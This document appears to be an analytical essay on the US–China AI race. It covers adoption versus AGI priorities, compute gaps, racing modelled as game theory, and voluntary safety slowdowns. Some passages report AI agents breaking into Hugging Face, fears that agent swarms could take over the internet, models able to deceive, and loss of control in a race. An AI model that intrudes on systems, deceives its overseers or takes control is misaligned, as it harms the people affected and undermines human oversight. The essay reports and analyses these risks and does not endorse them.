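The best use of extra effort depends on where a country starts. For A, bringing AI to another 1% of the economy adds 0.2 percentage points of output, while raising the gain from 20% to 21% adds only 0.1. B already uses its models so widely that a one-point better model adds 0.3 points, compared with 0.15 from bringing AI to another 1% of the economy. A therefore gets more output from spreading its AI, and B from improving its models, but the best choice also depends on cost, since one step might be far cheaper than the other.

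Proponents of AGI would point to the last two rows of the table. If better models are easier to adopt, A can raise both numbers at once. And if AGI doubled output wherever firms used it, A would be well ahead even with AI in only a tenth of its economy. Horowitz and Kahn's argument therefore holds only if the gains from better models are fairly modest or arrive slowly. They believe this, but the arithmetic can't establish it.

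### What keeps AI from spreading

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who wrote a book about DeepMind, thinks the obstacles to spreading AI are mostly human. In a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, he and Sebastian Elbaum used the phrase "singularity delusion" for the belief that a sufficiently intelligent model will work out for itself how to help each company or army that uses it. In *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, an interview recorded that June, Mallaby says a company may have to ask its customers for permission before it feeds their data to an AI, and has to find out who is liable if something goes wrong. He expects its managers to argue over who gets to use the system and who supervises it.

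A more capable model doesn't make any of this much easier. It might make fewer mistakes that someone could be liable for, but it can't sign a contract accepting that liability. Mallaby also points out that a country needs data centres and electricity to run a model for millions of users, as well as to train it. Those data centres may be hard to build at home. *FP! Week In Review #41*, a newsletter published in July 2026, reported that New York state had just stopped construction of new, very large data centres for a year.

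Armed forces face an extra delay because they have to certify software before they use it. At the Pentagon, an official must review a program's security and grant it "authority to operate" on a network, which can take many months. Mallaby puts Chinese models about eight months behind American ones. Suppose, using invented approval times, that the American armed forces take twelve months to approve a model and China's take three. American soldiers would then be using a model twelve months old, while Chinese soldiers would be using the equivalent of an American model eleven months old. Slow approval could therefore erase a technical lead. In his June memorandum on national security AI, Trump tried to address this sort of problem by telling agencies to adopt the technology faster.

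Very capable models can also spread more slowly because they are dangerous. Mallaby describes how in April 2026 the Trump administration took control of access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, so hardly anyone could use it for a long time. The government later allowed a broader release, then told Anthropic not to give foreigners access, and Anthropic cut off everybody. While that lasted, the most advanced AI in the country added very little to economic output.

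Public opinion may matter too. Mallaby thinks American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, and that these aims conflict. The "China shock" of the 2000s eliminated about two million American jobs over twelve years, a small share of the labour market, yet it turned much of American politics against free trade. He expects AI to provoke a similar reaction even if it puts few people out of work, and recommends measures such as wage insurance, which would replace part of the lost income when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (January 2026) cites surveys in which Chinese citizens are far more willing than Western ones to accept AI, and attributes this to decades in which technology visibly improved Chinese citizens' lives.

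### Who uses AI more?

Industrial robots are the best evidence that China is ahead. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 295,000 new robots in Chinese factories in 2024, or 54% of all new robots worldwide, and about 34,000 in American ones. But China has many more factory workers, and per worker it had only about 1.6 times as many robots as the United States in 2023. Many of these machines repeat a fixed movement and contain little or no AI, so the figures show that Chinese manufacturers automate quickly but are weaker evidence of how they use AI.

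Mallaby saw more direct examples when he toured Chinese technology companies in March 2026. AI cameras inspect the bullet trains between Shanghai and Beijing, a job mechanics used to do by crawling underneath. AI sensors measure river pollution so quickly that a downstream city can pay an upstream one to keep the water clean, then check that it has. But he was there for only eight days, and the companies chose what he saw. An equally selective tour of American firms could probably turn up equally good examples.

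Survey evidence is mixed. In 2024 the software company SAS published a poll of 1,600 business decision makers in several countries. In China, 83% said that their organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% in the United States. But 24% of the American organisations had fully implemented it, compared with 19% of the Chinese ones. The poll is more than two years old, so its results may be out of date.

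China's official AI Plus programme aims for AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to guidelines issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet. It isn't obvious what would count. If a new phone with an AI assistant qualifies, China could reach 70% largely through people replacing their old phones, with little effect on productivity. Victor Seow, a historian who also reviewed Ding's book, asks what counts as successful uptake and who gets to measure it. He recalls a Russian story in which craftsmen show great skill by fitting tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea, but leave it unable to dance. Officials who have to report 70% adoption might similarly promote uses of AI that look impressive but aren't useful.

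The Stimson Center credits central coordination for much of China's progress in deployment. Ding is more doubtful. He said that a central plan for AI written three years before his interview would have been built around computer vision, while one written at the time of the interview would have been almost entirely about language models. Local governments and firms can usually tell sooner when the technology has changed, so he welcomed China's gradual shift of decisions to the provinces and worried about recent signs of Beijing taking more control.

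Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, were Chinese. Low prices and demand for open models, which anyone can download and run, explain much of their popularity. The ranking shows where models come from, but not where people use them. If a start-up in Texas builds its product on a Chinese model, a Chinese laboratory gains a user, but the American economy gains the productivity, which by Ding's theory is good for the United States.

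American productivity doesn't yet show much effect from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published two estimates of growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026, 2.1% and 2.4%, both close to the average since the 1940s. A larger effect would be surprising if Korinek and colleagues are right that people used AI in only about 1.4% of all work in mid-2026. Even if AI saved a quarter of the cost of that work, productivity would be only about 0.35% higher. China's productivity is growing faster, but it has done so for decades, mostly because China has been adopting methods that richer countries already use.

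These measures don't show either country clearly ahead. China leads in factory automation and seems to have a more willing public, while the United States had the advantage in business software when Ding compared them. The measures also suggest that AI has spread through only a small part of the American economy. Horowitz and Kahn could therefore be right about how much there is to gain from adoption, even if they are wrong about who is winning.

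### Has China really given up the race for AGI?

Horowitz and Kahn say that China emphasises adoption but also invests in AGI. The Cipher Brief draws a sharper contrast, describing an America chasing permanent dominance through superintelligence while China builds industrial AI. According to Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many analysts are sure that China is determined to beat the United States at the frontier, while others think it is concentrating on deployment and plans to copy American advances once they appear.

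China's leading laboratories say they want AGI. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said it was his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate aim was superintelligence. American AI companies say much the same, and in both countries such statements may not reflect a company's real aims.

The Chinese laboratories' results are harder to dismiss as evidence that China cares about the frontier. In July 2026 the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that came top in a popular coding test. *FP! Week In Review #41* judged it roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the company's flagship until a month earlier, though the best American models were still ahead on broader measures. Asia Society thinks the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12 to 14 months to two or three. Jensen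 Huang, who runs the American chipmaker Nvidia and has a commercial interest in selling more chips to China, said China was "nanoseconds behind", according to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025). Whichever estimate is best, China would be unlikely to stay this close to the frontier if it didn't care about it.

How these companies make their money is weaker evidence of their goals. Anthropic makes its money by selling tools to businesses, but it also plans to automate AI research. The Cipher Brief reports that Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, earns over 60% of its revenue from helping businesses deploy AI, but it could also have goals beyond diffusion. DeepSeek gave its models away partly to attract research talent, which a laboratory would do if it wanted to build frontier models.

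China's official documents put more weight on applying AI than on advancing it, but they call for both. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI Plus across the whole economy and for China to take the lead in industrial uses of AI, as well as for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies. Chinese leaders have also used the Chinese term for AGI, including at a Politburo meeting in April 2023, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a much less ambitious goal.

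Ding, who reads the Chinese debate closely, thinks the usual contrast is nearly the reverse of the truth. He told The Wire China that China's leaders had studied the industrial revolutions and learned the wrong lesson, because in their policies they were preoccupied with making the country a world centre of innovation. They had been much better at meeting their targets for research spending than for education spending. He said this before AI Plus, which looks like a move in the direction he recommends.

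China may also emphasise adoption because it has less computing power. Colin Kahl writes in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%, a difference partly due to American restrictions on chip sales. A laboratory with a seventh of its rivals' computing power will look for cheaper models and practical products, whatever it hopes to build eventually. Americans who want to copy China's priorities may therefore be copying its response to a chip shortage. If China still put adoption first when it could get all the chips it wanted, that would be much better evidence of a different strategy.

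### Do better models help adoption?

Defenders of frontier research can argue that it is the fastest way to get AI more widely used. Businesses often reject AI systems that make too many mistakes, and better models make fewer. In a 20-step job, raising the accuracy of each step from 97% to 99.5% raises the chance of finishing without an error from 54% to 90%. That may seem a modest improvement to the laboratory, but it could let an insurance company check a sample of claims instead of every one.

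In the figures Horowitz and Kahn quote, 88% of pilots never reach full use. Some must fail because offices need better data and training, and others because the model isn't reliable enough and needs to improve. The figures come from 2025 or earlier, so pilots with the much stronger models of late 2026 should help to show which problem mattered more. If most of those pilots still fail, Horowitz and Kahn's explanation, that offices lack good data and training, will look much better.

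A better model sometimes makes little difference. Mallaby describes companies that let employees use as much AI as they liked. When the companies saw the bills, they began sending simple questions to cheap models and only hard ones to the expensive frontier model. They evidently found that much of their daily work didn't need the best AI. Earlier frontier research still helped them, because today's cheap models do what only the best ones could do a year or two ago. But a country could get that benefit by waiting, or by using someone else's model.

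Spreading AI also helps fund research, because customers bring in revenue. Without it, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to persuade investors to cover all of their training costs. The same chips can also be used both to train models and to run them for customers. Kahl notes that America's large share of the world's compute lets its companies train bigger models and also handle customers' requests. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre therefore don't choose between advancing AI and spreading it. They count at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to integrate AI into national security organisations and to integrate it into the economy, and argue that reaching the frontier first won't win all of them.

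That seems a better description than a choice between AGI and adoption, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its next billion dollars. On that question the critics have a point. Companies already spend hundreds of billions on frontier models and the data centres that run them, while nobody makes much money from cleaning up an agency's old records, so public money would probably add more if it went to the records.

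### Has AGI spending displaced adoption?

Pursuing AGI slows a country's adoption of AI only if it takes resources that would otherwise have gone into spreading AI. Horowitz and Kahn warn that this could happen, but neither they nor the others who make this critique identify an agency that cancelled a useful system, or a firm that went without one, because the money had gone to AGI. The United States spends heavily on frontier models and adopts AI slowly, but the spending may not have caused the slow adoption.

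If chasing AGI displaces the use of existing AI, it most likely does so by taking up computing power, since a chip can't train a new model and serve customers at the same time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent more than twice as much on computing for research and training as on serving its users. In a shortage, some of that capacity could have gone to customers at lower prices. But the obstacles Mallaby lists have little to do with the price of computing. A dispute over liability, for example, would still have delayed a hospital's use of AI even if computing had been cheaper.

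Talk of AGI might also slow adoption by frightening people. Mallaby recalls Amodei predicting on television that AI would disrupt half of entry-level jobs within five years, and graduates booing commencement speakers who praised AI. On a panel Mallaby chaired, two economists from Goldman Sachs and Yale expected unemployment of about 4.5% in three years' time, roughly the same as it was then. If voters block data centres or employees refuse to use AI because they believe the more alarming forecast, the AGI companies' predictions will have slowed adoption. But the graduates may just have been reacting to a hard job market, and nobody has measured how much such predictions change what people do.

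Pursuing AGI may cause these losses, but it clearly benefits users. OpenAI's investors in effect subsidise its customers, and they accept this largely because of what they hope the company will build. Horowitz and Kahn themselves advise the government to take advantage of OpenAI's and Anthropic's willingness to let agencies use their models almost free. Investors hoping for AGI are probably paying for some of the adoption that Horowitz and Kahn want.

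Washington's spending would be the fairest test, since the critics hope to persuade the US government. So far, AGI has displaced little there. Congress didn't create the Manhattan Project for AGI that its advisers recommended. One bill on AGI, introduced by Senator Mike Rounds in July 2025, would have required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee, which costs almost nothing compared with the billions that Horowitz and Kahn want for computers and data. The Pentagon's slow approvals and scattered records also long predate its interest in AGI.

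## Would the first to reach AGI keep the lead, and what does racing cost?

Spreading ordinary AI is a good strategy for a country that has decades to benefit from it, but a much worse one if reaching AGI a few months before others would let a rival dominate them. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that rivals can no longer resist it or catch up. Most people who want the United States to race think AGI would provide one. Most of their critics doubt this or think that believing it makes the race dangerous.

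### How months could become years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, argued for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to arrive soon after AGI, because automated researchers would improve AI much faster than people do. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could then work on weapons, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

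At that speed, a short lead becomes a large one. Suppose AI begins to produce ten years' worth of research, at the old pace, every year, and one country reaches this stage six months before another. By the time the second country reaches it, the first will have gained five years' worth of research. With a two-year lead, it would have gained twenty years' worth.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20-to-30-year technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and at least roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, but the coalition had guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000–50,000 people and more than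 3,000 tanks. He thinks "mere months" might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. He also thinks a lead in superintelligence might overcome even nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it could control its systems and still be ahead, while a country only two months ahead would lose its lead. He doubts that a treaty would help, because each side would be tempted to break it and fear that the other was about to. He wants democracies to get well ahead and then set safety rules for everyone else, as the United States did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

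Officials have made the argument more bluntly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several of them in order to disagree. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of making AI reliably do what people intend. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Even Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

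### What the second country can copy

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think a leader's advances often help its rivals catch up. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek later built some of its models on Meta's open ones, and Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to figure out DeepSeek's methods.

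The fastest and best-known case of catching up followed OpenAI's release of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Earlier models began answering straight away, whereas o1 first worked through a problem at length. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked and was worth putting money and chips into. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which could do much the same thing.

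OpenAI must have had the method working before September, so its real lead was longer than four months. DeepSeek may also have been working on the idea already, since researchers had discussed it for years. More importantly for Aschenbrenner's argument, o1 was a product. A laboratory with an AI that could improve itself might keep it in-house, leaving rivals no release to learn from.

Keeping such a system secret would be difficult, though. Researchers change employers, and Arbel and Tokson consider private, networked data centres an easier target for spies than classified nuclear sites. Aschenbrenner also wrote that China could easily steal the key algorithms, or even a finished AGI, unless the laboratories greatly improved their security. He argues that America should therefore impose strict security on the laboratories, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that it can't expect to stay far ahead.

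Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, by distillation. A developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. But distillation works only while the follower has access to the leader's model, and a company that only copies answers will struggle to overtake the leader.

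Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who wrote Asia Society's critique of the race, disputes that China's progress comes mostly from theft. He says researchers in China now produce more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and laboratories in both countries distil each other's models. The American coding company Cursor claimed to have trained its own advanced model, which turned out to be an adapted version of Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

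A few countries and companies have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that these technologies depend on factories, enormous investment and manufacturing skills that nobody has fully written down, whereas AI advances spread through papers, products and people. That is a fair description of algorithms, but not of the chips that run them.

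### Four years behind in chips

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which let them estimate how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the data centre contained.

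They estimated that Horinger's capacity is equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing power, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth. Of the other Chinese sites they examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

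One data centre is a small sample, but chip production supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, with about a twenty-fifth of the total computing power. Huawei's best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. American export controls are a large part of the reason, because they stop China from buying the lithography machines needed to make the densest chips, and Chinese versions probably won't be ready until after 2030. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind for the rest of the decade.

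The difference is smaller when all data centres are compared by the power they can supply (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*).

| Measure, 2026 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI data centre, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 (Horinger) | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) |
| AI chips made by the leading designer | 1.5 million (Huawei) | About 6 million (Nvidia) |
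| Capacity of all data centres | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |

Chinese companies have ways around the chip shortage. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, says they rent the equivalent of a million H100s from data centres abroad, about twelve times Horinger's capacity. It forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027, a figure they could reach only if Washington let them keep renting. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, as Kahl describes in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). By the time Graylin wrote, a few months later, the commerce secretary's remarks suggested that none had been sold, and China's government was making companies ask permission to buy them.

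China has plenty of electricity, and Yew and Wen think its power build-out could help it narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, 2026). Aschenbrenner made the same point in 2024, noting that China had built about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Abundant power lets a country run less efficient chips, but it still needs enough of them.

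China is about four years behind in chips but only months behind in models. Graylin estimates the gap in models at two or three months, and Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than 6–12. Graylin takes this contrast as evidence that denying China chips doesn't preserve a lead. That may be too strong, because Chinese models might have caught up by now if Chinese laboratories had been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

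The chip gap would matter most if AI research were automated, as in the scenario Aschenbrenner describes. Automated researchers need chips both to operate and to run experiments, so if American companies have seven times as much compute as Chinese ones, they can run about seven times as many equally good researchers. R1 shows that a company with few chips can copy one discovery, but not that it could keep up with a rival making such discoveries every week.

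Arbel and Tokson reply that extra compute brings diminishing returns. If each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by one step, seven times as much compute improves it by about 0.85 of a step, which is a useful lead but hardly a dominant one. The lead would grow without limit only if automated research more than made up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which is possible but unproven.

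### What would winning mean?

A lead is decisive only if its owner can use it before rivals catch up. Graylin points out that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, yet the Soviet Union still built its own. The United States wasn't willing to use its weapons to stop the Soviet research programme.

Arbel and Tokson think the winner of an AI race would face the same choice. Since the race has no finish line, one country could secure a permanent victory only by conquering the other, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. They argue that if officials mean this by winning, they should tell voters openly.

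Aschenbrenner might answer that superintelligence would make submission quick and almost bloodless. But an attack on a nuclear power would have to work almost perfectly. If a country has 600 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 99% of them, six are left. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks that an AI could hack. Nobody can be certain what a superintelligence could do about this, but a president would have to be very sure of success before trying.

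Slow military approval of new software can also erase a short lead. Graylin cites reports that the United States used a 20-month-old Claude model to plan recent operations against Iran because newer ones were still awaiting approval. A government would probably shorten the process in an emergency.

Hacking is probably where a short lead could do the most harm, because an attacker needs no factories or new weapons. Graylin doubts that a lead would last even here. He says that soon after Anthropic's Mythos became famous for its hacking abilities, tests showed that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 was about as good. One company's advantage may therefore be brief, but both companies were American, so the example doesn't show how long a country's lead would last.

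### How racing can make both sides less safe

When one country builds up its defences, others may see a threat and respond, which leaves everybody less secure. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Beijing may see a huge American investment in AI as a bid for dominance, and China's response then seems to confirm American fears. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of an AI race can create one.

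Ordinary military technology also causes security dilemmas, but the belief that AGI would be decisive adds a reason to attack early. A country that expects to lose everything when its rival finishes may decide that war now is less dangerous than waiting. This risk depends on making AGI an explicit goal more directly than most of the other harms do, because neither side would start a war to stop the other from developing ordinary commercial software.

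*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, by hacking it or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and presents it as a source of stability, because the threat should deter states from making such a bid if they all know about it.

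Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise. Progress toward AGI is gradual and mostly hidden inside data centres, and governments don't agree on what AGI is, so they could easily disagree about whether a rival had come too close to it. One side might bomb a data centre over what the other considered an ordinary training run.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason for racing to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage. But if governments know it would, rivals have good reason to attack, and competitors in a hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build. Even the winning government might gain so much power that its own democracy didn't survive. The argument is hard to answer for anyone who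 wants to race for a decisive advantage, but it doesn't quite prove that racing is a mistake, because a dangerous race could still be better than letting a dictatorship win unopposed.

Hurrying also leaves less time for safety. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes an executive order that would have set up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Trump was due to issue it on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, telling reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models 30 days before releasing them.

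This is unusually direct evidence that fear of losing a lead has affected a safety measure, though Politico reports that opposition from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks also played a part. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the situation to the nuclear rivalry of the late 1950s and wants the superpowers to move quickly to arms control. Graylin adds that China has closed most of the gap in models even though its AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, so some safety rules must be compatible with fast progress.

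### A game with two countries

A simple game shows why two countries might race even though both would prefer not to. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whichever country builds it first, and a disaster would be worth −500 to each, whichever one caused it. If both race, each has an even chance of building AGI first. If neither races, both get zero.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country and a disaster is worth −500 to each. The risk of disaster is 10% if both race and 5% if only one does, since a country without a competitor can take more care. If both race, each has a 45% chance of winning without a disaster, which is worth 45, and a 10% chance of disaster, which is worth −50, so each expects −5. A country that races alone expects 95 from the prize and −25 from the risk, or 70 in total. The country that holds back expects −25, because it faces the same risk with no chance at the prize.

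Each country therefore races whatever the other does. If its rival races, −5 is better than −25, and if its rival holds back, 70 is better than zero. Both end up with −5, when they could have had zero if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, though at higher risks the payoffs produce different games.

| Risk if both race | Risk if one races | Both race | Only one races |
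|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | −5 each | 70 for the racer, −25 for the other |
| 20% | 10% | −60 each | 40 for the racer, −50 for the other |
| 22% | 18% | −71 each | −8 for the racer, −90 for the other |

With risks of 20% and 10%, a country whose rival is already racing does better to stay out, because racing gives it −60 and staying out gives it −50. But racing is still the better choice if the rival stays out. Each country would like to be the only one in the race, so each has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

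With risks of 22% and 18%, a country no longer wants to race, even if the other holds back. Both are happy to hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same. But if either expects the other to race, it will race too, because racing then yields −71 and holding back yields −90. This is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own. In Graylin's version, the stag feeds both for a month, a hare feeds one for a week, and anyone who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

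Graylin thinks Washington wrongly treats its rivalry with China as a prisoner's dilemma, and that the commercial part of it is closer to a stag hunt. He sees superintelligence as the stag, which America is hunting alone while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. He wants both countries to focus on ordinary AI for now and pursue superintelligence together later. The comparison is strained, because no one in a stag hunt can catch the stag alone, but America might be able to build superintelligence alone. It works better if the stag is joint restraint. That version is closer to what Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma".

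Communication helps much more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, each country needs only good evidence that the other is holding back, so inspections and regular contact could be enough. Amodei has welcomed the White House's small steps of this kind towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country would race even if it were certain the other wouldn't, so an agreement also needs penalties.

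Repeated dealings can provide those penalties. Graylin recommends tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other side's last move. A country that cheats this year loses cooperation next year. But this works only if the cheated country can still retaliate, and a decisive strategic advantage would prevent that. Someone who believes such an advantage is possible will therefore find tit-for-tat unconvincing in the last stage of the race.

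The table also omits the strongest argument against restraint, that holding back gives the other side the lead. It treats second place as harmless unless there is a disaster. Suppose living under a rival's AGI instead gives the loser a payoff of −40. At risks of 20% and 10%, racing against a racer is now worth −76 and holding back −86, so racing is again the better choice. Any loss above 20 reverses the result. Aschenbrenner and Vance clearly think that Chinese dominance would be very harmful, so they can accept a high risk of disaster and still want to race. But −76 each is far worse than the zero each side would get if both held back, so the loss from coming second also makes a reliable agreement more valuable.

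### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

It seems natural that a big enough disaster would frighten countries into slowing down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a model, first circulated in December 2025, in which it doesn't. Two countries are close to finishing AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it first. If the winner takes everything, their payoffs are:

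Deploying first = π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Coming second = −(1 − π) × D

Here π is the probability that the AI is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is the loss to each country from a disaster and I is the investment. D appears in both lines because a disaster hurts both countries equally. It cancels out when a country compares the two lines, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice.

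If the AI is 80% likely to be safe, a disaster means a loss of 500 and the investment is 20, a country does better by deploying first than by coming second whenever the prize is worth more than 25. But it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 150. Between these values, it deploys even though it expects to lose. With a prize of 100, for example, it expects −40 from going first and −100 from going second. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger. If the loss doubles to 1,000, the bottom of the range stays at 25 and the top rises to 275.

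Believing that you are more careful than your rival makes things worse. If a country thinks its AI is 85% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, going first seems to save it another 25 (5% of 500). The people most worried about a disaster may then be in the greatest hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the statements of Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. Amodei rejects that description of Anthropic's strategy. He says the aim is to set an example that other companies will copy, rather than to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

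The result depends heavily on the assumption that the other country will deploy if this one waits. If the rival might wait too, in which case both get zero, then with the numbers above waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of that is greater than 60%. Tan discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint can be stable if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the benefit of being first. He says their model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes countries already in one. It isn't obvious that the United States and China have reached the point where neither could believe the other would wait.

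Tan suggests two remedies. A regulator could require a developer to post a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed AI without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the disaster to one country, since two countries would suffer it. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this, but even a smaller deposit would discourage haste. The other remedy is to promise the runner-up a share of the prize. In the example the share would have to be about 45%, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting that. Inspections would calm the early stages of a race, but they could also set off a sprint if they revealed that one side had nearly finished.

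### Slowing down alone

Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters small enough to survive, won't slow the race. One test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident made OpenAI pause its model training, and Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. In September Amodei cited the same incident when he called for slower progress, fearing that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. So the warning changed what some companies said and did, but they stayed in the race.

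Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when others proposed a pause. The models of that time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed independent evaluators inside every leading company, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments.

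On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic wants to use it to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment.

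Anthropic's delay of training until January will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The figure is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can keep finding better methods and have them ready when training starts.

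If the estimate is right, the six-week delay also gives competitors very little, because Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress, a small part of a lead of a few months. Most of the safety benefit must therefore come from how the company uses the time, such as making its models harder to steal, rather than from the delay itself.

Lifland expects more from a different measure, a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, and Amodei has suggested that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

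| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies throughout the period of fastest progress. Repeated waits work better than a single delay because a company that uses each model to build a better one would lose another two months in every round of that feedback loop.

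Few people outside Anthropic think one company can make a slowdown work alone. A report summarised by Fudan University warns that a laboratory that pauses by itself falls behind without achieving its safety aims, and proposes that leading laboratories in several countries pause together, with checks that they have stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that an earlier slowdown was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than occasional decisions to slow down. Karpf objects to leaving the decision to Amodei, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

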